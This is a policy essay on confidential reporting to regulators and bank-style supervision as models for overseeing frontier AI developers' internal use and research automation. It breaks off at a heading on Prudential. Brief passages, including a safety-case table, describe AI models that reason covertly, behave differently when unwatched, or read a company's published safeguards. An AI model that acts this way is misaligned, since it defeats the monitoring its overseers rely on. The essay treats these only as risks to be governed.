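# Confidential reporting to bank, nuclear and drug regulators as a model for AI development

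## Confidential reports to regulators, and why they are proposed for AI research

Confidential reporting means giving a regulator information that it may use but generally may not publish. American banks, nuclear plant operators and drug companies all tell government agencies things they would rather not make public, such as a portfolio of doubtful loans or a death in a drug trial. Over the past three years, researchers, advocates and legislators have proposed similar reporting for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the interest is now in how far these companies use AI to do their own research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require firms to disclose this.

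### Public and confidential disclosure

Companies are careful about what they publish because competitors, thieves and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it. They can tell a regulator more in a confidential report, which only the regulator reads. However, nobody else can then check what a company reported or how the regulator responded.

AI companies have reasons to keep some safety information confidential. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A case from November 2026 illustrates how much can be withheld. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had studied from inside Anthropic how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest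 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The public therefore has only part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, whereas a regulator with a duty of secrecy could have read all of it.

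METR has read confidential company information, but outside evaluators have no right to see it. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) quotes two people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another person told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Both companies disputed parts of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it keeps a right to sign off reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. METR has disclosed that for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study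 of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. It also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships. An agency that can demand documents by law depends less on a company's goodwill.

Governments have their own reasons to favor confidentiality. It gets them fuller answers, lets them press a firm to fix a problem before the public panics, and keeps them from publishing a guide for attackers. It also spares them scrutiny. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the US government's new process for advanced AI took shape in 2026 with many details confidential. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI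 Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want more reporting but generally favour making it public, reserving only particularly sensitive information for the government. They argue that most frontier developers in the United States and China already understand the industry-level technical facts, so publishing them would give little away, and that the public interest in how each company automates its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. But they want the law to compel publication only of information about risk management, not of these facts. Anthropic's redactions three months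 later suggest that at least one company considers its own data much more sensitive than they do. Readers of the redacted text cannot tell whether a rival would have learned anything from what was removed.

### Five questions about any reporting regime

"Reporting to the regulator" covers arrangements with little in common, and five questions help to tell them apart:

1. What triggers a report? It may be an accident, a date in the calendar, a plan to do something risky, or simply an official's request.
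2. How soon is it due?
3. Who receives it?
4. What protects it from release?
5. How does anyone check that it is true and complete?

Banks report mostly when their supervisor demands it. Officials oversee large banks continuously and can ask for almost any record at any time, on whatever deadline they set. Examiners check what the bank tells them against its books. The resulting examination reports and ratings belong to the supervisor, and the bank may not disclose them without permission.

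In nuclear power, regulations list the events that an operator must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The most urgent must be reported within hours, with a written account to follow. The NRC publishes most of these reports and stations inspectors at the plants.

A company that plans to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a confidential file, then wait 30 days unless the agency allows the trial to start sooner. During the trial, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects on shorter deadlines. FDA inspectors can compare what the company filed with the records at the trial sites.

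People who propose bank, nuclear and drug reporting as models for AI often group them together, but the three differ sharply in secrecy. Bank examinations and drug files are largely secret, while most nuclear event reports are public. A system of confidential event reports from AI developers could use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's triggers and deadlines, but would need another model for confidentiality.

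### Internal use and research automation

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, including models it has not released. It can begin long before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch and that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Internal models are often the most capable a company has. Some staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Internal models also often work close to the most sensitive systems, including the code that trains their successors and the files of numerical parameters, or weights, that make up a model.

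Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. It ranges from an assistant that fixes a programmer's bug to a system that chooses the experiments, runs them and builds the next model. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company aims for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research in a feedback loop, with capabilities growing faster than companies can test them or governments can prepare, and fewer humans watching the work.

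Evidence from inside and outside the companies conflicts on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Fist and colleagues found that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The companies hold the data that might settle the question: how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, how many research staff they still hire, and how often a human reviews the work.

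Outsiders see little of this for several reasons. Outside testers and ordinary users never get to try a model that isn't released. Companies may also become reluctant to release the models that help their research most, because a release would help competitors too. The public may therefore see less of AI as it gets better at research. Even published accounts rely on private data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's public risk report of February 2026, found that the company's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. The law fills few of these gaps, a problem Kwon and Casper (2026) examine in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. California and New York require periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but specify little about what a summary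 must contain.

### "Responsible reporting" in 2024

In April 2024, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) published *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a fairly full proposal for sending such information to government in confidence. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from within the industry. President Biden's executive order on AI had recently required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but did not specify precisely what the reports should contain.

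The main proposal is differential disclosure, which means sending different information to different recipients. Developers would share details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, its training data and upcoming training runs, only with government. They would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers. This safety information includes test results, dangerous capabilities and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use of a model but not how the company built it.

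Kolt and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate safeguards, which other companies ought to learn about, from commercial advantages, which a developer would like to keep. They give examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity instead of a definition. A new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions, for instance, is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. The proposal also leaves open when reports should be due. A deadline set a fixed number of days before release is easy to state, but a threshold of capability or risk may be harder to define.

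Kolt and colleagues warn that developers might fear lawsuits over what they report, and that a duty to disclose test results might discourage thorough testing. They suggest safe harbours, legal provisions that would shield a company from liability arising from its participation, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The receiving agency would need secure systems, technical staff, legal authority and independence, a combination they describe as a new capability for governments to develop.

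The US government used emergency industrial powers to collect information privately from AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a standing reporting rule that September, but never finalised it, as Fist and colleagues recount. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would revive the approach for internal use of AI, with periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce.

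### What a report on internal use should contain

Two papers of 2026 tried to supply the contents that the laws leave open. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, wrote a list of questions for developers about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some are simple to answer, such as how long models generally run without a human steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days). Others touch strategy, such as what share of the computing power spent on running models inside the company goes to those that do its research. Knowing that companies would resist answering everything, they picked four questions to put first:

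- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do on seeing it?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question bears most directly on research automation because the answer shows how much of the work people still review. Charnock and colleagues see minimal downside to answering it publicly. They suggest private reports only for a fuller version that would also track the defects found, since those data could expose gaps in oversight. In general, they want a public summary with a fuller confidential version for regulators or trusted evaluators. They also argue that confidentiality could avoid adding to competition between developers. If a company announced that it had shifted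 a large share of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to do the same, and the disclosure would speed up the trend it was meant to monitor.

As well as answers, the IAPS guide by Delaney and colleagues asks the developer for a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that its internal use of AI models is acceptably safe. The case must address two dangers: AI models that misbehave on their own initiative, and employees or contractors who misuse or steal them. For each danger, the developer sets out evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

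| Danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misbehaviour | Skill at AI research and software engineering; ability to reason covertly | Conduct when the model appears to be unwatched; logs of past misbehaviour | Permissions; code that enters use without human review; tests of monitoring |
| Insider threats | Help the internal model gives beyond public models, for instance with weapons | Staff vetting; security violations | Number of people with each level of access; logging; defences against coercion |

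The guide suggests that companies track research automation by reporting the fraction of software tasks in their own codebase that a model can complete, the computing power spent on AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, and the cost of running AI for research compared with researchers' salaries. Delaney and colleagues concede that even the first measure is hard to define, because someone must decide how to count tasks and how much human help a model can get on a task that still counts as "autonomous".

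The insider-threat material would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex. A description of who has access to the weights, how the company monitors them and how it vets its staff would help a spy. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests for the same reason. The material on AI misbehaviour is more suitable for a public summary, with redactions. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might itself read what the company publishes about its safeguards, a problem no bank supervisor has had to face.

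The two papers nearly agree on timing. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The IAPS guide also recommends reporting at least quarterly, with a new report within 14 days when a more dangerous model or a serious incident undermines the previous safety case. Under both proposals, any earlier report depends on the company noticing and admitting that something important has changed.

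They disagree more over which models count. The IAPS guide focuses on systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can use it too. Suppose a company releases its best model and uses the same version, with the same safeguards, to do most of its research. The company might have little new to report under the IAPS approach, but Charnock and colleagues' definition would cover the research use. The wider definition seems better for a government that wants to track research automation.

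The weakest part of both schemes is checking what companies report. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to state the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, explain omissions, and include enough technical detail for others to repeat the tests. This would make a careless report easier to spot, but the company still chooses and supplies the evidence. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can inspect its models and systems. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak, because companies leave a written record that regulators can use if their claims later turn out to be false. This deters companies only if regulators can learn from another source that a claim was false.

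## The case for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised

Supervision is continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand information and decide how to act on it. Three federal agencies do most of the supervision of American banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own the largest banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many banks with state charters. People who want similar supervision for AI developers are mostly thinking of the very largest banks, which get far closer attention than small-town lenders do.

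### From data reports to formal orders

A large bank sends its supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on its lines of business, risk management and internal controls. Michael Bennett, who wrote an essay supporting similar oversight for AI, notes that supervisory staff spend most of their time reviewing these reports. Some events have their own deadlines. A bank must report a serious computer breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026).

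Each of the biggest banks has its own team of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve gave each of the eight most important holding companies a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people. Each team plans its work a year at a time and regularly meets people at the bank, from directors to specialists in one line of business. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, who studied how these teams work, give an example of a question supervisors ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" That question would be hard to put on a form. The OCC tends to keep staff permanently in the banks' offices, while British supervisors mostly work from their own.

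The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains that examiners evaluate a bank's activities, risk management and financial condition, and can run a targeted examination of a single known or potential risk. They mostly check whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's summary is inadequate or misleading. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have also done more "horizontal" examinations, which cover the same topic at several banks at once. Critics had complained that teams studying one bank at a time missed the dangers that arose between banks.

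Supervisors then give the bank a confidential rating, generally every 12 to 18 months if it is in satisfactory condition. Banks receive a score from 1 to 5 under CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Large holding companies receive three ratings, for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bad rating can stop a bank from buying competitors or entering new businesses.

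When examiners find a fault that the bank must fix, they write it up as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank replies with a plan and a timetable, and the examiners close the matter once they are satisfied with the repair. Under a new Federal Reserve instruction cited by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the criticisms in an examination report should not differ materially from those the examiners raised at the final meeting with the bank.

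A finding of this kind is not a legal order, but if the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating or negotiate a private agreement. They can then turn to formal enforcement, which includes issuing cease-and-desist orders, imposing fines, removing executives and, at the extreme, ending the bank's deposit insurance. The law generally requires the agencies to publish final orders, so the public may first hear of a dispute at its last stage. Officials also decide whether to escalate, and at Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank they escalated too late or not at all.

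### Confidential supervisory information

Examination reports, ratings and the letters between a bank and its examiners are all confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve defines this term in Part 261 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020). The definition covers nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work, anything derived from that information, and any part of a document that would reveal it. It relies on a freedom-of-information exemption written for bank examinations.

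Suppose a bank's risk department writes a memo about doubtful property loans. Part 261 does not stop the bank from publishing its own copy, which is an ordinary business document, but the Federal Reserve's copy is confidential supervisory information. If the department later adds a paragraph about what the examiners thought of the loans, that paragraph is also confidential supervisory information, even in the bank's copy.

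The Federal Reserve's Board owns all such information, and disclosing it requires written permission from the Board's General Counsel, with some standing exceptions. A bank may show it to its own directors, officers and employees and those of its affiliates, to its lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who need it and have agreed in writing to protect it. The bank may also share some of the information with other bank regulators if its contact at the local Reserve Bank agrees. The Federal Reserve can also share it with those regulators on its own initiative.

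Anyone who wants to use the information in a lawsuit must show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality, and must commit to getting a protective order from the court. A bank that receives a subpoena for the information must promptly tell the General Counsel.

In court, the agencies rely on the bank examination privilege, which protects supervisory and examination records and correspondence, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The privilege exists so that banks and examiners can be candid with each other. It belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it. It covers opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material, and a judge can override it for good cause.

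A company that voluntarily shows its lawyer's advice to a government agency usually loses the right to withhold that advice from everybody else, including people who are suing it. Congress made an exception for banks in 2006 in a separate statute, 12 USC 1828(x), under which a bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor in the course of supervision keeps its privilege against all other parties. The statute covers only submissions to financial supervisors, so it would not protect an AI developer that gave the same kind of document to the Department of Commerce. Unless Congress wrote an equivalent for AI developers, their lawyers would have good reason to keep the most candid internal assessments away from the regulator.

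The secrecy rules may soon loosen. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) proposed to let banks share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, such as merger talks and hiring a senior executive. The OCC would claim ownership only of information in its possession, and would delete a reference to criminal penalties that it believes has made banks too cautious. The FDIC had proposed similar changes in June. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) notes that material differences from the Federal Reserve's rule would remain. The comment periods for both proposals closed on October 5. Until the OCC adopts its version, national banks still need its approval for most disclosures.

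The OCC's reasoning is relevant to AI because it is a supervisor's own account of the harms of secrecy. The OCC argues that the current rules give too much weight to confidentiality and deprive the public of information needed to hold the agency accountable. Yet it still holds that supervision depends on candour, and that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers or even start a bank run. AI developers have no depositors, so the equivalent harms would be helping competitors, thieves or attackers. These harms vary more from one document to the next than the risk of a bank run does.

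Regulators have also begun to collect less. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the bank agencies said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data and use alternatives such as reading it at the bank. They also promised to tell banks about data breaches at the agencies within 72 hours, twice as long as banks have to report their own. Pape points out that nobody can enforce this promise.

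### Narrower examinations since 2025

Supervising AI developers like banks would mean something somewhat different now than at the start of 2025, because bank supervision has changed. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and to avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation". Newsday reported that industry groups praised the change and the previous head of supervision criticised it. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced these instructions in April 2026 with a more detailed set. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the new set favourable to the banks on balance, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

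The OCC and FDIC went further and put similar limits into a binding rule, in force since November 2, 2026. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) summarises the rule's definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual ground for a formal order. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners now apply much the same test to matters requiring attention, but they can also issue one for a breach of banking law, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe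 or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

The share of banks with more than $100 billion in assets that count as well managed has also risen sharply since 2024, to about 80% (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). But the Federal Reserve relaxed the definition in November 2025, so a holding company can now be "well managed" with one deficient rating out of three. The findings behind the ratings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the banks themselves improved.

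An AI examiner would mostly look at processes: whether a company ran the tests it promised, who reviews the code that AI writes, and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring. AI development has no agreed equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. An examiner who had to show likely material harm before criticising these processes would often have to wait until the danger was obvious. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* covers a related complaint about bank supervision. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called for scrapping the new limits on bank examiners, which could obstruct oversight of risks that AI creates for banks.

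### Why supervision might suit AI

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills describes supervision as two combined powers. Officials can obtain non-public information without opening a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They can then use their judgement to choose a response, from giving informal advice to delaying a product. Wills argues that this suits a field in which nobody can yet write good detailed rules, because officials learn as they go and can tighten their oversight if serious risks appear.

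Under Wills's scheme, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them. At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn of new capabilities before the public did, and could monitor how developers use AI tools in their own work.

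Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for supervising an industry: no other approach can achieve the goal, supervision can achieve it, and the goal is important enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to show, since governments have barely tried the alternatives.

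Bennett builds on Wills but puts more weight on two features of supervision for the largest banks: officials watch continuously, and each team concentrates on one firm. Bennett finds this full package only in finance and nuclear power, and gives five reasons why AI should be next:

- **Gaming.** Companies learn to satisfy a predictable report while defeating its purpose. They find this harder when an official can ask for anything.
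- **Complexity.** Understanding a large bank takes several people working on it full time. AI companies are also large, and nobody understands their technology well.
- **Speed.** A bank can go from sound to failing between two scheduled examinations. Much of the danger from AI may arise during development, when models do AI research inside the company, and checks tied to product releases would miss it.
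- **High stakes.** Teams like these are expensive, and only the prospect of very costly accidents justifies them.
- **Few firms.** Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, fewer than the eight bank holding companies that get the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision.

Of these arguments, the one from speed is the most persuasive for research automation. A company could hand much of its research to AI between one model release and the next without doing anything a release-based rule would catch. The argument from gaming is weaker, and Bennett is unsure why gaming is a worse problem in some industries than in others. Bennett also warns that banks and nuclear plants may be supervised intensively for political reasons, so the existence of such supervision does not prove that it works.

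Bennett would have supervisors see whatever evidence a company's own safety team relies on, including models' written reasoning, logs of their outputs, versions without safety filters and occasionally training data. Bennett would exclude training algorithms, expecting them to be of little interest to supervisors and very sensitive commercially. This exclusion seems wrong for research automation, because better algorithms are among the main things automated research would produce, and an official who never saw them would struggle to judge how much the AI had contributed.

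*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), supports part of the same conclusion for a different reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers as companies, as much financial regulation does, instead of particular models. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

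Ball and Ramakrishnan also show how a rule about models could fail once AI does research. Suppose a model large enough to fall under the law discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a powerful successor with less computing power than the law's threshold. Someone would have to decide whether the law covers the successor because it covered the original model. A rule that covers the company avoids this question. They suggest that developers could report new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, and report major risky decisions in between. But they take no position on how strict the regulation should be, so their argument supports company-wide reporting more than it supports resident examiners.

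### A blueprint for AI supervision

The most detailed plan to adapt bank supervision to AI came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026. The plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover any developer that has trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Internal use would count as deployment. Each developer would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, and the government would check that the framework is good enough and that the developer follows it.

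One group of officials would test the models, and a standing oversight team, patterned on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the company's safety practices. ARI wants both because each can catch problems the other misses. Testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and the oversight team can find that the company never ran the tests it promised. A safety incident or a whistleblower's complaint could prompt an extra examination.

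ARI proposes a separate system of confidential reports on research automation, mainly because it fears that faster research could outpace the government's cycle of setting and checking standards. It wants the reports to start early, before human oversight shrinks, and expects them to help settle whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls.

| Filing | Due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
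| Regular | Every quarter | Measures of automation in four categories of research work; state of human review |
| Material change | Within four business days of discovering the change | Measures of the gain in automation; any safety response it has triggered |

Where possible, companies would report measures that an examiner can audit. The main example is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's autonomous output a human examined. Charnock and colleagues made a similar question about human review one of their four priorities.

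A high rate of review can still mean very little. An engineer who approves 2,000 AI-written changes in a day has, on paper, reviewed all of them. ARI therefore adds a test of whether oversight is meaningful, with four conditions:

- Humans can and do intervene in the AI's outputs or actions before these enter the wider research process.
- The volume and speed of the work still allow a supervisor to assess each distinct action properly.
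- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review procedures keep material human control over autonomous decisions.

The second condition is the strictest, and a company that automated most of its research would probably fail it. The blueprint does not make failure an offence in itself. The immediate effect would be that the government learned humans were no longer really checking the work, which may be the most useful information a report on research automation could contain.

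ARI would exempt trade secrets in the filings from freedom-of-information law and store the filings under security suited to their sensitivity. The public would get a periodic industry-wide report, plus summaries from individual companies in only one of the four categories, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight. Knowingly false statements and missing records would bring penalties, but a company that corrected its own errors in good faith would be protected. ARI also promises that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone". Because of the word "alone", the regulator could still use a filing as evidence that a company had broken its own safety framework. Such a company would therefore have a reason to describe the facts as favourably as it could.

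ARI took the timetable from securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. Those filings are public, so investors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers look for mistakes in them. Only the government would read most of what AI developers filed, so the plan depends on the standing team. The blueprint also leaves many details to later rules, and a four-day deadline will mean little until someone defines a "material" change in automation.

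### Objections and replies

Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. Bennett writes that officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or may absorb its outlook after years of daily contact with its staff. Supervision makes both more likely than fixed rules do, because it gives officials more freedom to choose what they investigate and punish, and because secrecy hides their choices. The danger is greater still when companies pay far more than a government can, as AI developers do.

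Defenders reply that banking has developed remedies. Wills lists several, including moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, and dividing the work among agencies so that no single one is worth capturing. ARI would also rotate examiners and restrict moves between government and industry. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that a dedicated team is meant to build, and a long wait would put off the AI researchers an agency most needs to hire. Horizontal examinations, also on Wills's list, seem to offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks for AI. There are so few frontier developers that one group could ask them all the same questions and notice when a colleague had been too easy on one. Even so, Bennett accepts that some risk of capture is unavoidable.

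The opposite worry is that officials will use their discretion arbitrarily. Wills acknowledges that supervision is in tension with the rule of law, that companies may not know how to comply, and that overzealous officials could block useful products. Banks have complained of this for years. The American Action Forum, a think tank, sees the 2026 rule on matters requiring attention as a way to reduce overreach by examiners, whose findings were influential though not binding. Wills replies that discretion also lets an official respond mildly, starting with informal advice, whereas a rigid rule may offer nothing between approval and punishment.

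ARI relies more on legal limits. Under its plan, an emergency order to halt development or withdraw a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI adds that the Trump administration already prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers already face official discretion, and a statute could at least make it reviewable. But such limits also remove some of the flexibility that Wills considers the point of supervision.

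Scope creep is the tendency of a supervisor's job to grow until it burdens firms and distracts officials from the worst dangers. Wills would confine the job to the most capable systems and the most serious risks. Bennett would leave issues such as privacy and discrimination to other regulators, though this is "easier said than done". ARI's blueprint would cover only a handful of companies and end the programme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. During those nine years, however, it would do much less to limit how much the regulator could ask of each company. The law would start with five areas of risk. The regulator could add others but could not summarily remove any, and the minimum level of safety could never fall.

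All of these objections assume that supervisors find out what is going on, but Bennett concedes that they may not. Banks make staff use company systems for business messages so that supervisors can read them later, but staff can still talk privately in person. Supervisors also cannot read everything, so they depend on the firm to select and organise what they see. Bennett replies that a firm caught hiding something can expect a more painful investigation, and that regulators with weaker powers would do worse. Still, the power to ask for anything is of limited use to an official who does not know what to ask for. British financial regulators try to fill this gap with Principle 11, which requires firms to volunteer information.

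## The case for a general duty to tell the regulator

A general duty to inform requires a firm to tell its regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, without listing the events to report. Financial firms in Britain have had such a duty for more than two decades. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, imposes it as Principle 11 of its Principles for Businesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, imposes it in nearly the same words as Fundamental Rule 7. Both inherited the duty from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which they replaced in April 2013.

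### What firms must report, and when

Principle 11 requires a firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively, and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". The principle covers unregulated as well as regulated business, and takes account of what other companies in the same group do, so a London subsidiary may have to report problems at its American parent.

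The details are in chapter 15 of the FCA's Supervision manual. The FCA Handbook's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* combines binding rules with guidance on what Principle 11 means in practice. One of the rules requires a firm to notify the FCA immediately if:

- it fails to meet the basic conditions for authorisation;
- something could seriously damage its reputation;
- something could stop it from serving customers adequately and cause one of them serious harm;
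- something could have serious financial consequences for other firms or the UK financial system.

The rule also covers events that have not happened yet, if the firm has information which reasonably suggests they may happen in the foreseeable future. The FCA tells firms to weigh both how likely an event is and how bad it would be, so a firm may have to report an unlikely event if the consequences would be severe. Other rules cover fraud, lawsuits, insolvency and significant breaches of the FCA's own rules.

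The guidance on Principle 11 gives further examples, such as plans to launch a new type of product and significant failures in a firm's controls. In June 2026 the FCA added several about harm to customers, including any problem that may affect at least 40% of a product's customers or cost the firm £10 million in compensation. The FCA says the duty "includes, but is not limited to" these examples, so a firm cannot justify not reporting an event just because it isn't on the list.

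Under Principle 11, the FCA expects a firm to raise relevant matters "at an early stage, before making any internal or external commitments", but it sets no deadline in hours or days. A phone call is often enough, but the firm should write if the matter is complex or the FCA may need to act.

A general duty makes the firm judge what its regulator would want to know, whereas a list of reportable events lets officials decide in advance what matters and leaves the firm to check whether an event fits. The firm can breach this duty by staying silent, even if it never lies and nobody asks it a question.

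### Goldman Sachs, 2010

In the Goldman Sachs case, an American list and the British general duty applied to the same fact. In September 2009, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman employee, in a "Wells notice" that they intended to recommend legal action against him over the marketing of Abacus, a mortgage-linked investment. Tourre had worked on Abacus in New York but had since moved to a job in London that required the FSA's approval. Goldman's London company did not tell the FSA about the notice until April 16, 2010, more than six months later, when the SEC made its complaint public.

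Several senior managers in London had known about the notice, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2010). They assumed that the lawyers would tell whoever needed to know, but nobody told the London compliance department. The people handling the case in New York regarded it as an American matter. The FSA accepted that Goldman had not withheld the information deliberately, but still fined it £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because the firm settled early. The fine also covered a lack of care and weak internal controls, so it doesn't show how much the FSA would have fined Goldman for the failure to report alone.

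In the United States, firms had 30 days to report a Wells notice to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. FINRA's *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices* says that Goldman took more than seven months to report the one sent to Tourre. The 30-day limit made the breach easy to prove, but it did not make Goldman report promptly. In both countries, the staff who knew about the notice did not tell the staff who dealt with the regulator. An AI company could make the same mistake if its researchers found a problem and a separate policy team wrote its reports.

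The case is weak evidence that a general duty catches what a list would miss, because the FSA had already said in its guidance that firms should inform it of potential proceedings against people in approved jobs.

### Prudential, 2013

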